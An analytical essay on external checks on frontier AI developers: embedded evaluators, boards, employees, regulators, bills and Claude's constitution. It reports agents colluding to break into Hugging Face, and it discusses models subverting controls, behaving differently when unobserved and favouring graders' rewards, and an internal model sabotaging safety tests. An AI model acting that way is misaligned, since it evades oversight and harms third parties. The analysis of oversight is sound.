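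The largest harms can exceed what a company can pay. Anthropic plans for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion. If they cared only about money, they would refuse to spend $11 billion to remove the risk. Staff who joined because they fear such a catastrophe may want to spend much more, but they have to persuade the people who control the budget.

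## Who can check an AI developer

Staff who want a developer to spend more on safety may need support from someone the company can't overrule. That support might come from outside evaluators, boards, governments, customers, or perhaps even the AI models. How much each can help depends on who chooses and pays it, what it can see and publish, and whether it can block the company's decisions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

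In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the first of these embedded evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings but, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), cannot veto their conclusions.

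An assessment that METR published in November shows what such access can uncover. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, which put the speed-up just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a correction that nobody with only the public version could have made.

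METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed that threshold.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That aim is reasonable, since faster rivals would make the race more dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it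 could and could not discuss. Still, a second evaluator cannot repeat METR's work from the published version, whereas the engineering colleges could repeat the Gujarat auditors' measurements.

Developers sometimes redact less. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the full report, none of the four had removed anything important to its conclusions.

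### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes it as a response to Anthropic's. In November, the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
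- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards high-scoring answers.
- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares Transluce's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

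| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing |
| What can it see? | Internal tools, records and staff, though Anthropic can decline requests | A few models and selected tests, records and safety documents, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
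| What can it publish? | Its conclusions, with some evidence redacted | Findings about released models only, with non-public information redacted |
| What can it stop? | Nothing | Nothing |

The ban on publishing findings about internal models leaves a large gap. A developer may use its strongest model for months before releasing it, or never release it, and that model could do the most damage to the developer's safety work.

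OpenAI also limits what evaluators can learn from its staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive discussion. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

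Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar right to list the access it asked for and didn't get.

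An earlier investigation suggests that this right is worth having. In August 2026, METR used OpenAI's records to establish that hundreds of AI agents had worked together, against the company's intentions, to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. When they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back and gave them fuller records. But OpenAI decided which events they could examine, and excluded its own response and a later break-in to its own systems.

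In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stand by their conclusions, but an evaluator that needs to be invited back is partly answerable to the company it judges. Myerson saw the same difficulty in Hurwicz's circle of guards.

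### Can a friendly evaluator be a check?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone. Gyges also suspects that investors in Anthropic indirectly fund METR through grants, but concedes that part of this is a guess.

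Amodei has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Gyges's best reply is that a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, though doing so after a critical report would look bad.

METR's record counts against the idea that friendship stops it from criticizing developers. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating research. METR then published an updated review, saying it expected Anthropic to change the report. An evaluator can therefore get a developer to argue more carefully, but METR had no power over how Anthropic acted, and its review did not require the company to delay a model.

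Evaluators can sometimes test a model without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR carried out without the companies' involvement. METR could do this because both companies publish their models' weights. Such outsiders can test a finished model as much as they like, but they learn little about how the company trained it or used it internally.

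### Boards that can dismiss the chief executive

Evaluators with no power to stop a developer's actions can still report to people who have that power. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It can also bring the committee any disputes about access.

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the foundation appoints and can replace the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares. Most of the money it can give to charity therefore depends on the company's success, which may conflict with its duty to restrain the company for safety. If halting a release reduced the company's value by $40 billion, the foundation would lose about $10 billion.

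The nonprofit's board has used its greatest power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. It said that he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave few details. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal right to act, but it lacked people willing to carry on under its decision. As Myerson argued, a rule holds only while people expect others to follow it. Many of the employees also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

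Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have used it to appoint directors such as Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. Choosing a director is a slow and indirect way to stop a dangerous project, because the director must first hear about it and then persuade colleagues. The founders and employees can also overrule the trust.

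Unlike an evaluator, a board can in principle demand any document in the company. But directors usually learn what is happening from the executives they supervise. An unredacted report from an outsider would give them a second source. Such a report might have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, when few people outside the boardroom knew what Altman was accused of.

### Staff who object or leave

Employees see more than evaluators do, and a developer can't easily replace a large number of them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to slow automated AI development. An employer could easily have ignored or punished a single signatory. Much like Myerson's courtiers, they reduced that risk by acting together. But they asked the government for help and did not threaten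 to stop working.

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

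A resignation is a believable warning because the person who resigns gives up a lot to make it. It also removes someone who might have objected to the company's next decision. If the most worried employees leave first, those who remain will be more comfortable with what the company is doing, and management will face less resistance.

Employees who stay can report their concerns to the authorities. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer in another role may have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. This is a significant gap, since much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

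### Lawsuits, inquiries and bills

Governments are the only outsiders that can force a developer to hand over evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI*. A court has yet to test the allegations. A lawsuit can make internal documents public and lead to penalties or court-ordered changes, but it usually begins after the harm and can take years.

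The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents before anyone sues. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Its authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that secretly breaks a published safety promise may face a penalty, while one that never made the promise may not. Unless a law requires safeguards, this gives developers a reason to promise less.

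In September, leading Republicans still wanted to leave safety to the companies. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said developers had a corporate responsibility to make their technology safe. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December, the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and members of Congress had put forward three serious bills. None of the bills has become law.

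All three bills would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they would do this:

- The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside developers and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow.

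In July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version, like the other two bills, leaves stronger state laws in force.

Government evaluators would answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can remove METR at will, because a developer could neither choose nor dismiss them. The White House has asked for auditors hired by the developer, which is closer to the old arrangement in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. The SAFE AI Act's weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, the company could make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made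 in three years at the old rate.

Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would check models only before release. A developer could still train a dangerous model and use it internally, unless the regulator used its other powers.

Someone would also need to check the regulator. A government that can block a model can use that power against a company it dislikes, or approve a weak safety case from one that supports it. It may also want the most capable models for its own military and intelligence agencies. Publishing the reasons for each decision and allowing appeals to the courts would make favouritism harder, though secrecy rules could hide the evidence here too.

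### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

Amodei set out his own proposal for Congress in November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

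Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan for AI regulation was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. Some people who want stricter rules also distrust the companies proposing them. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

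Sacks gave a simpler answer in September when, by Saunders's account, he told Amodei to "go ahead", since Anthropic and its peers are the frontier. But the earlier example of two developers shows why a company might want a law. A developer that waits alone loses, but both gain if a rule makes both wait. A rule can benefit a company and also make everyone safer, so the benefit to the company isn't evidence that the rule is bad.

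Capture becomes a real concern when a rule burdens competitors more than the company that proposed it. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million. The risk of capture therefore depends heavily on which companies the rule covers.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October counted models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier systems. Sacks argued that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years.

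Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized the same draft as too weak. He considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Both critics could be right, because a bill that put light duties on many companies would burden the small ones and hardly restrain the largest, as a rule shaped by regulatory capture would.

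The November plan is harder to dismiss as capture, because some of its measures would hurt a leader most. A power to block training applies first to whoever is training the most dangerous model. The proposed wait would also hold back a fast developer more than a slow one. For example, a leader that needs 180 days to build each new generation works a third faster than a rival that needs 240. If both must add a 90-day wait, they need 270 and 330 days, and the leader is only 22% faster.

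The leader still gains if the law exempts it from something stricter, such as a general pause or strong state laws. The details of the measures also matter more than the list of them. Government-appointed evaluators would restrain Anthropic much more than evaluators Anthropic chooses, but either would satisfy a law that only required evaluators to be present.

### Models told to refuse their maker

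The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 contains a check on Anthropic itself. If the company asks for something seriously unethical, Claude should object and may refuse. Claude must never help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. Anthropic wants Claude to obstruct such attempts by refusing to cooperate, as some soldiers and officials have done.

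Under the constitution, Claude should refuse openly, as a conscientious objector would. It should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining, even if it has strong evidence that Anthropic is guilty of extreme misconduct. In that case it should withdraw its help and become passive. For now, it should also rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation.

These limits make sense because a model that resisted its developer whenever it judged the developer corrupt would be very dangerous if its judgment were wrong, or if someone had tricked it. But they leave the developer in control, since it wrote the rule, trains the model to follow it and can train it to stop. If the model refused to help a plotter, the plotter could retrain it, and Claude's own rules forbid it to resist.

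A single model is also a weaker check on a plot than a group of people. If a plot needs 20 officials and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 88%. If 20 copies of a model with the same 10% chance do the work instead, and all respond in the same way, the chance is 10%. Anthropic hopes that training can make refusal far more likely than that, but a change to the model that removes the refusal would remove it from every copy.

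Claude's refusal to join a plot is most useful against people who can give it instructions but cannot change its training, such as a customer or an employee acting alone. An executive could try to retrain Claude to comply, but would need engineers to help or fail to notice, so the refusal would at least make the plot harder to carry out alone. However, the constitution does not fully cover some specialised models, and a plotter would prefer those.

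Since the constitution is public, an evaluator can test whether Claude obeys it, but a pass would still leave some doubt. Apollo Research reports that its work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they prefer. A model could therefore refuse an improper order in a test because it had learned that graders reward refusals, then obey the same order when it believed nobody was grading it. To rule this out, evaluators would need to examine how the company trained the model and how the model behaved in real internal use. Apollo's work at OpenAI will cover both, within limits that OpenAI sets.

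### Rivals and customers

If Mowshowitz is right that Altman was answering Anthropic's pledge, competition brought embedded assessors to OpenAI. But it did not hold Altman to his promise to give them access like an employee's. Two months later, OpenAI offered something much narrower. Rivals can copy the announcement of a safety practice more easily than the practice itself, and only people who read the contracts will notice the difference.

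Rivals have a motive to find fault with one another and the skill to test one another's public models, but they cannot see inside one another's companies. Competition can also keep a developer's conduct hidden. It was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence.

Customers, unlike truck drivers at a checkpoint, can take their business elsewhere. A large buyer can use that threat to insist on an independent audit. The threat is weaker if every developer offers similar terms, or if the buyer has built so much around one model that switching would take a year.

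Customers also cannot stop buying a model that the company never sells. Brinsa points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. If that internal model sabotaged a safety test, customers would have no reason to complain until its successor reached them, and perhaps not even then. People who use no AI may also bear some of the risk, but they cannot put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription.
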